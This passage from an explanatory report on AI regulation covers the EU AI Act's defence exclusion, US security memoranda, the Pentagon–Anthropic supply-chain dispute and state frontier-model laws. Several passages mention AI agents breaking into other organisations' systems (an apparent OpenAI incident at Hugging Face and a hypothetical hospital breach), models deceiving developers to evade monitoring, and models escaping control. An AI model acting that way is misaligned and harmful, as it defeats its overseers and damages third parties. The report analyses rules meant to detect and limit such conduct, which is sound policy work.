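A company can therefore avoid the rules for its military business by making a separate edition only for defence customers, but not by selling its ordinary product to an army as well.

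### Whether the exclusion covers the model

Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, whereas the research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) cover "AI systems or AI models". Going by the wording, a company's duties for a general-purpose model still apply when it supplies the model to a defence ministry in the Union. The omission could be an oversight, but the legislators included models a few paragraphs later.

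A ministry's lawyers could argue that the first part of Article 2(3) protects national-security powers generally, without limiting the protection to AI systems. If officials in Brussels could demand the test results for the model inside a French weapon, France might well object that this interfered with those powers. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a member state withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

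The dispute matters in practice only for a model that its maker sells solely to defence customers. If the maker also sells the model to the public, the model duties apply because of those sales. The AI Office can then ask the maker how it assessed the model's risks, but it can't ask the army how it uses the model. A ministry that trains its own model and keeps it doesn't supply anything in the course of a commercial activity, so it probably never places the model on the market and doesn't need the exclusion.

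### The treaty and the negotiations

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Recital 24 of the EU AI Act cites this to justify excluding national security and defence from the Act. For defence, it adds that public international law is a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force.

The treaty left open how wide the exclusion should be. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. In December 2022 the member states' governments agreed on a version that added defence and national security and dropped the word "exclusively". The European Parliament stayed closer to the Commission's text. The final wording, agreed late in the three-way negotiations, kept the governments' wider list of purposes but restored "exclusively" to the article, although the opening sentence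 of recital 24 still lacks it.

Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the Act's exception is hard to reconcile with the case law of the Court of Justice. The court has held that EU law still applies when a government imposes duties on private companies for national-security reasons in a field that EU law covers. Only what the state does without involving a private company falls outside EU law. Article 2(3) of the Act applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it also exempts the private companies that the court would keep under EU law.

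A future ruling could therefore narrow the exclusion. However, the EU's legislators don't have to regulate everything the treaties allow them to. The case law is a good answer to a government that says the treaty required them to exclude private contractors, but it doesn't show that they had no right to exclude them.

### A bank, a police force and an army

Suppose the company in Lyon builds its model into a system that searches documents, photographs and video and ranks the results. It has three customers.

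The bank uses the system to score loan applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. Once the requirements for high-risk systems take effect, the company must manage the system's risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible, and the bank will have duties of its own.

Police forces can use AI to search recorded video for suspects. The EU AI Act classes many police uses of AI as high-risk and bans others outright, such as predicting from someone's personality profile alone that they will commit a crime. A police force from outside the EU may be exempt from these rules if it works with European authorities under an agreement with adequate safeguards for people's rights.

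The army uses it to pick out vehicles in drone footage. Nothing in the Act governs this use, even though a mistake could kill people. If all three customers buy the same product, the company must still make it comply because of the other two. If the army buys a separate defence edition, no system duties apply to that edition. Read literally, the Act imposes the same duties on the underlying model in all three sales.

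If the army lends its edition to the police for a week to watch the crowds at a football tournament, the Act applies during that week, and the police should make sure that the system complies. The Act stops applying once the army has the system back and uses it only for defence.

The line is much harder to draw for a domestic intelligence agency. The agency might use the system to follow a protest group, call this national security and pass names to the police, who arrest people. If that label is right, the Act does not cover the agency's use, but it probably covers the police's use of the results. Vogiatzoglou expects it to be difficult to separate national security from public security, which the Act does cover. Where the same officers do both jobs, an outsider could hardly tell which purpose they had.

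### The argument over the exclusion

Supporters of the exclusion have practical reasons as well as legal ones. Product-safety law requires makers to explain how their products work and to report failures, but an army that did this for its targeting software would help its enemies. Market regulators also have little experience of the law of war. The race objection is most serious here, because a country that slows its own forces but not its rivals' could lose a war as well as a market.

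Civil-society groups, including European Digital Rights and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, campaigned against a broad exclusion. They feared that governments would use the national-security label for surveillance that the Act forbids the police to carry out, and that private companies doing the work would be exempt too. The exclusion covers the Act's bans as well as its paperwork, so an intelligence agency doesn't have to obey the ban on social scoring. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

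The need for secrecy is a better reason to withhold an army's test results from the public than to have no outside inspector, because judges and parliamentary committees in several countries already examine intelligence agencies in secret. The EU could have asked each member state to give such a body the job of inspection, although governments that wanted the exclusion would probably have refused. Other law still applies in part. For instance, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. But the court can act only after someone brings a case, and people under secret surveillance seldom know they have grounds for one.

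### The same clause in other rules

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty excludes national defence, which has been outside the organisation's remit since its founding statute of 1949. It also excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. The treaty could therefore cover some accidents that the AI Act may miss because of its own testing exclusion, but not accidents in a defence ministry's testing.

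In the United States, the White House sets the rules for AI in the federal government, with separate rules for "national security systems". These include weapons, intelligence and command systems, but not ordinary administrative software such as payroll. President Joe Biden's memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, came with a list of forbidden uses, including removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

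On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. Agencies must get the most advanced commercial models to their staff "without delay" and remove unnecessary barriers.

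The new memorandum requires military and intelligence agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and correct it. Agencies must also test and evaluate systems, obey the Constitution and privacy law, and avoid unauthorised surveillance. The memorandum set a 90-day deadline for a new policy on governing AI in national-security systems and another for a classified annex. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* praises parts of the memorandum, identifies gaps, and discusses what Congress should do next.

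Because the president issued these rules, a president can withdraw them as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's. The memorandum creates no enforceable rights, so nobody can use the rules to sue the government.

The Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement, has loosened rules of this kind. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department's revised AI directive covers its intelligence units and national-security systems. The chief AI officer can now waive any requirement, including the list of prohibited uses, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy and the officer documents the reasons. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that limits the department can waive are not real rules. He objects that the officer needs no independent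 review, doesn't have to tell Congress and can grant a waiver with no end date.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A seller can try to limit military AI through its contract where the law doesn't. Anthropic tried this in 2026, and the Pentagon responded by excluding it.

Anthropic had been an early supplier. The company said in June 2024 that it was the first to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In July 2025 it was one of four American companies to sign Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. The military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera.

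The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons, because it thought today's models were too unreliable for them, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it regarded as a violation of fundamental rights. On 27 February, after the talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The same day Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally keep for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He made the formal decision on 3 March, under two laws.

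The Pentagon argues that soldiers can't rely on a tool whose maker may object to the mission. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the department's fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic has described, and the two sides haven't reconciled their accounts in public.

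Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results:

- In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law, a section of the code governing the armed forces. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation". She held that officials had punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.
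- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one.

The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude once it was running. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also relied on occasions when Claude had refused government requests, though Anthropic had since fixed those problems. The majority held that this law, unlike the one in the California case, doesn't require a hostile motive.

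The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law as concerning suppliers that might sabotage a product or steal data through it, and its history as concerning hostile states. She distinguished such suppliers from a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Almost any software maker can update its product, so the majority's reasoning could apply to nearly every supplier of AI.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and 17 former national-security officials supported the request a week later. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that Hegseth announced his conclusion first and found reasons afterwards, and that AI companies will stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban. On 18 November the administration opposed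 a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases aren't many to predict from. On 20 November the request was still pending and the designation still in force.

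The Pentagon kept using AI despite the dispute. It used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. By 1 May it had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems, and in September it said it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. NSPM-11, signed in June, had already made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can, without the government's approval, block, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects these principles to become terms in government contracts.

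The race objection also applies to companies. A supplier that sets limits alone loses the customer to suppliers that don't, and the customer gets its AI anyway. The Pentagon can fairly say that an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights, and that a company could set foolish limits as easily as wise ones. But "all lawful uses" is a weak limit where legislators have passed few laws about military AI.

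A European company would be no better protected. The AI Act's exclusion would leave it with only its contract and no regulator to appeal to, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

### What does bind state programmes

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds states whatever technology they use. Their forces must distinguish fighters and military targets from civilians, must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take precautions to spare civilians. Commanders remain bound by these duties when they let software choose the target.

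Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops or buys a new weapon to check whether international law would forbid its use. This duty applies from the development stage, and the AI Act has few rules that do. China and the EU countries are parties to the Protocol. The United States isn't, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. However, each state judges its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. A general-purpose model that writes code or summarises intelligence may not count as a weapon.

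Defence ministries also set rules for themselves. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued that summer that people still don't agree on what an autonomous weapon is, which makes any rule about them easy to avoid. Congress could put limits into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported one attempt in July, which was still at the early stage of a committee vote.

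More than 50 governments have also endorsed an American-led declaration of 2023 on responsible military use of AI, which is not legally binding. In February 2026 only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not. The American and Chinese presidents had agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

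Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in a dedicated UN group of experts since 2017. The group has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, under a mandate that runs to the end of 2026. It works by consensus, so a single military power can block the outcome. The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, but its resolutions on the subject aren't binding. In December 2024 it called for further talks by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among the three.

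Almost all of these rules concern weapons and the use of force, and few would help with the dangers of building a very capable model. Suppose a Korean defence laboratory repeated OpenAI's accident and its agents broke into a hospital in Lyon. Humanitarian law wouldn't apply, because the two countries are not at war. The AI Office would have nobody to fine, and the hospital would probably fail if it sued Korea in a French court, since states usually have immunity for military activities. France could demand compensation from Korea, but it would have to find out whose agents they were.

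### China and other states

China's main rule for generative AI wouldn't reach its army. The 2023 measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public. Like the European rules, they are triggered by market access. The army also answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, not to the internet regulator that leads enforcement of the measures.

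Outsiders know about China's military AI mainly from what China publishes. Its 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentized" warfare, and its 2017 national AI plan called for closer links between civilian and military research. Purchasing notices are more detailed. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed tens of thousands of notices from 2020 and found 343 AI-related contracts for purposes such as drones, intelligence analysis and electronic warfare. They estimated that the army was spending at least as much on AI as the Pentagon, though neither side's figures are complete. The notices leave out the most secret work and do not show whether the systems the army ordered worked.

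In 2024 Reuters reported, citing scientific papers, that researchers with links to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone could download, into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Meta said the researchers had no permission. Unlike Anthropic, which could refuse to sign a contract or cut off a customer, Meta couldn't take the model back.

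The rest of the evidence comes from governments with a stake in what it shows. NSPM-11 claims that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but offers no evidence. It also orders the intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign AI, which suggests that Washington isn't satisfied with what it has. Public sources don't show whether the Chinese army has trained a leading general-purpose model of its own or mostly adapts commercial ones. China's diplomats said in 2018 that they wanted a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. China's definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once launched, so almost any real weapon would fall outside it.

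Other countries are not much more open. Much of what the public knows about Israel's targeting software comes from anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine in 2024, and the Israeli army disputed their account. Britain publishes its defence ministry's rules for AI, but not its weapons reviews. Without agreements that let states inspect each other's projects, governments have to guess how careful their rivals are, and military planners will usually assume the worst.

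## American laws that bind developers before release

A government has more power over AI companies on its own territory than over another country's defence laboratories, and it can use that power before the companies sell anything. California and New York have passed laws that impose duties on developers when they train a very large model, and Illinois has passed a similar law that adds independent audits. These laws cover some things the EU AI Act leaves in doubt, such as a company's use of its own unreleased models.

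### When the duties start

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. This is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The imaginary Californian model that took 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore bring no duties under SB 53.

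A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to train one and "intends to use" that much computing power. For example, a company that begins a 90-day run of 2 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate will pass the threshold on day 45, but it is a frontier developer from day 1 because it planned the whole run. Later training also counts, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and 2 × 10^25 afterwards is a frontier model, although neither stage would be enough alone.

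Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Because the definition includes storage and use, a company can't defend itself by saying it hasn't sold the model.

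Some duties apply only when a developer releases a model. The developer must publish a transparency report, covering matters such as the model's intended uses, by the time it makes the model available to a third party. Giving outside testers access doesn't count as a release.

### What California requires

The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders, and the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

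Large developers must also send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the Office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't see them. Legislators removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

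Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. A company whose weights are stolen therefore doesn't have to report the theft under this law unless it leads to death or injury.

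A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so this part of the definition of an incident would probably matter most in a similar case.

The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that speaking out contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and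 give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. These rules could alert the state to an internal model it would not otherwise learn about, but legislators removed contractors from their coverage.

Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. The company in Seoul has an annual turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum penalty for one violation is roughly 0.005% of its turnover, compared with up to 3% under the EU AI Act.

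Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company can find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model it has deployed and have no duty to reduce it. The advocacy group is right that the law contains no such general duty, but the company's framework must describe how it applies mitigations, and a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. How much protection this gives depends on the company, which sets its own thresholds and could comply by writing a weak framework and following it.

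Another Californian law, AB 316, has since January 2026 barred defendants accused of causing harm by developing, modifying or using AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously (Orzechowski, Touma et al., 2026). The rule helps the victim of an escaped model whether or not the model was on sale.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed an amended version in March 2026. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it, as the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the final version is closer to California's law and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must publish a similar framework and send the state similar summaries about internal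 use. The main differences are these:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Registration | None | Large developers register, and renew at least every two years |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
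| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle serious-incident risks | None in the Act |
| Geographic limit | None in the text | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

The 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company therefore can't always wait to finish its investigation. If a company missed four quarterly summaries and a court treated each as a separate violation, it could owe at most $4 million in California and $10 million in New York.

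New York has also set up more ways to enforce its law. A new office in the state's financial regulator will run the registration system and oversee the large developers. In November 2026 the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks. The centre could give New York an independent check on a company's claims if the company lets it examine unreleased models.

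### Illinois and the question of who audits

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has requirements similar to California's, according to The Paypers. It adds annual independent compliance audits for large developers from 2028. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test its framework promised, but if the audit only checks compliance, it won't help when the framework promised too few tests.

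Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they check. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan sees a possible conflict of interest because evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test. An auditor that reports too many problems may lose future contracts. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators.

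Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether California should require evaluators to work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. An evaluator inside a company could watch staff use a new model and notice when they gave it new permissions, which an official reading a quarterly summary could not do. Researchers from METR have done some of this work, but only because companies agreed to let them in.

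### Developers who fall outside

These laws apply from training onward, but their heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a frontier model and use it only to build a better one. With no revenue, it wouldn't be a large frontier developer under California or New York law. It would have to report critical incidents and, in California, respect whistleblowers' rights, but it wouldn't have to publish a framework or send summaries about internal use. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the attorney general couldn't seek them even if the start-up hid an incident.

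California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem in the law's preamble, which says that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, with the aim that "large" should cover well-resourced developers. A test based on spending or investment would cover the start-up.

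The laws also have limited geographic reach. A court probably wouldn't apply SB 53 to the Seoul company if it had no customers, staff or computers in California. The law has no territorial clause, so read literally it would bind the company once it trains a frontier model. But California courts generally presume that a state statute doesn't apply to conduct outside the state unless legislators clearly intended it to, and they need some connection between a foreign company and the state before they can hear a case against it.

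New York's law doesn't cover a developer whose models have no connection with the state. If the Seoul company sells an old model to New Yorkers and keeps a newer one at home, only the old model seems to fall under the Act. But California's law requires a company it binds to cover all its frontier models in its framework. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's limit could help the Act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts states' power to burden interstate trade. Illinois faces the same constitutional limits.

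California can regulate the leading American developers because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Its rules can therefore cover models that are not for sale, whereas the EU's power over foreign developers depends on their wanting to sell to its customers. California has little power over a Chinese developer with no business in America.

The state laws don't fill the gap for military programmes either. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

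### What regulators still cannot see

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal proposal, and found three gaps in how they treat internal deployment. Their comparison shows that making a law apply at development solves only part of the problem.

One gap is that the two state laws explicitly mention internal use but don't explain when it becomes "extensive". A company might let 40 engineers try a new model for two weeks, then let 400 use it for a month, and say at each stage that it was still testing. Kwon and Casper suggest that legislators could base duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Regulators would find that hard to check. They could more easily check a cap on the total computing power a model may use before assessment, but a cap might miss a dangerous model that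 used little computing power.

Another gap is that companies assess a model at one moment, while an internal model keeps changing. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company can treat each change as too small to disclose. The next quarterly summary may mention the total effect. But if a state learns of a dangerous ability three months late, and the model has already helped to train its successor, the state can do little with the information.

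Regulators also can't see inside the companies. Both laws require summaries of risk assessments, not the test data behind them, and Kwon and Casper found that neither law provides an independent way to verify the summaries. New York's register will show which large developers operate in the state, but not which models they use internally or what those models can do. A company that makes a materially false statement about its risks breaks both laws, but officials have to suspect the statement before they can challenge it. By contrast, the United States stations inspectors at nuclear plants, where they can see monitoring data as it comes in.

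The laws' defenders think companies should write the rules for now because companies know most about the technology. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If California had prescribed particular tests in 2025, companies might now be spending money on tests that their models have learned to recognise.

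Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. They describe the law as a way to gather evidence, under which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. They say officials still have to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They also say California needs better outside evaluation, enough information about serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

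Kwon and Casper's findings suggest that the checks in this arrangement are weak so far. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model. Most of the leading practitioners have ties to one side or another, and the Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic.

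There is little evidence about the laws' results. The Office's first public report on incidents, with anonymised and combined figures, isn't due until 2027, and New York and Illinois won't begin enforcing their laws until then.

### Federal measures that wait for release or consent

The federal government has mostly opposed state AI laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a national framework to replace them, but Orzechowski and colleagues point out that the order itself doesn't override any state law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks despite this opposition, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

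The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, looks stricter than any state law. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, and it would ban developers from deploying a model without taking part in the bill's evaluations. Kwon and Casper note that the duty to take part would arguably cover a company that trains a model only for its own research. But the bill defines deployment as releasing a model outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that never released one. The department also could not demand anything from a developer it did not know about.

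The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It had not become law by the start of December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks leading developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026). An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day review, and the White House shelved it after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Developers may refuse to take part, and even those that agree have nothing to submit if they keep a model to themselves, because the 30 days count back from a release.

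Two days after that order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but let them regulate how people use AI. The ban could cover much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A state might argue that a company using its own finished model is deploying it rather than developing it, so the outcome would depend on how the final text defined those terms.

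In return, the draft would put binding federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These include assessment by an independent third party, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. A strong federal audit could be better than state rules that rely on companies' summaries, particularly if it covered models before release. But states would lose power during three years in which companies expect AI to take over much more of their research. The draft was still a proposal in December 2026, so the state laws remained in effect.

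In September 2026, after the summer's accidents, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Internal controls can apply to a model from its first day of training, so the accord could in principle reach further than the June order. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company under pressure could drop its promises when keeping them became expensive, which is also when they would matter most.

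The new Congress could change this after January. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants stronger AI rules, reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four other senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump, who opposes binding rules, would take 11 other senators and up to 40 other House members.

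Wiblin thinks some narrower measures could win wide support in both parties. One would require companies to secure their model weights against Chinese theft before they train more powerful models. This would be a national rule triggered by development, and supporters could defend it as a way to protect the American lead.

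## What the race objection still covers

A law that made American companies guard their model weights against Chinese thieves would bind nobody in China. By the logic of the race objection it should help China, yet Chinese companies would lose a cheap way to catch up. So the cost of a one-sided rule depends on what the rule makes developers do, and three questions help to work it out:

1. Does the measure bind the rival too?
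2. Does it slow the developer at all?
3. Does the developer or its country gain from it even if the rival does nothing?

The race objection applies fully only to measures that bind one side, slow it down and pay off only if the rival adopts them too. A measure that binds both sides gives neither an edge, and one that slows no one creates no handicap. If a measure's gain at home outweighs the delay, a country should adopt it alone.

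### What a slowdown costs

If a rule slows a company's research by 10% for 24 months, the company ends up 2.4 months behind where it would have been. Its lead over a rival that keeps up its old pace shrinks by the same amount. In general, the loss is the share by which research slows multiplied by the number of months the rule lasts.

Losing 10% of research effort to paperwork would be a lot. If a company with 2,000 researchers assigned 20 of them to write risk reports full-time, it would lose about 1% of its research effort, or about a week over two years. If OpenAI's new rule on severe alarms stopped a training run for two hours a week, OpenAI would lose about nine days of training over two years.

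A review before release delays customers' access to a model, but the company's staff can go on using it and training the next one. A rival therefore gains time in the market but not in research, unless the reviewers also stop internal work.

The calculation also assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that China keeps pace only with American help. If half of Chinese progress came from following American models, a 10% slowdown in America would slow China by 5%, and the lead would shrink by 1.2 months instead of 2.4.

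Finally, the same delay matters more when AI is improving faster. If the length of task that the best model can complete doubles every four months, a company that is 2.4 months late has models that handle tasks about a third shorter than they otherwise would. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same delay would cut the length by more than half. This is why people who expect AI to speed up AI research worry so much about small delays.

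### How long the American lead is

The most careful public estimate of the gap comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a statistical model that gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, with the chance of success depending on the gap between them. Examiners use a similar method to compare students who sat different exams. CAISI then fitted a trend line for each country and measured how far apart in time the lines were.

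On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model appeared only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and some were not public, so DeepSeek had less chance to train for them. The gap also varied by subject. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one mathematics test, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but only 32% on a set of hard hacking problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that models anyone can download, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026.

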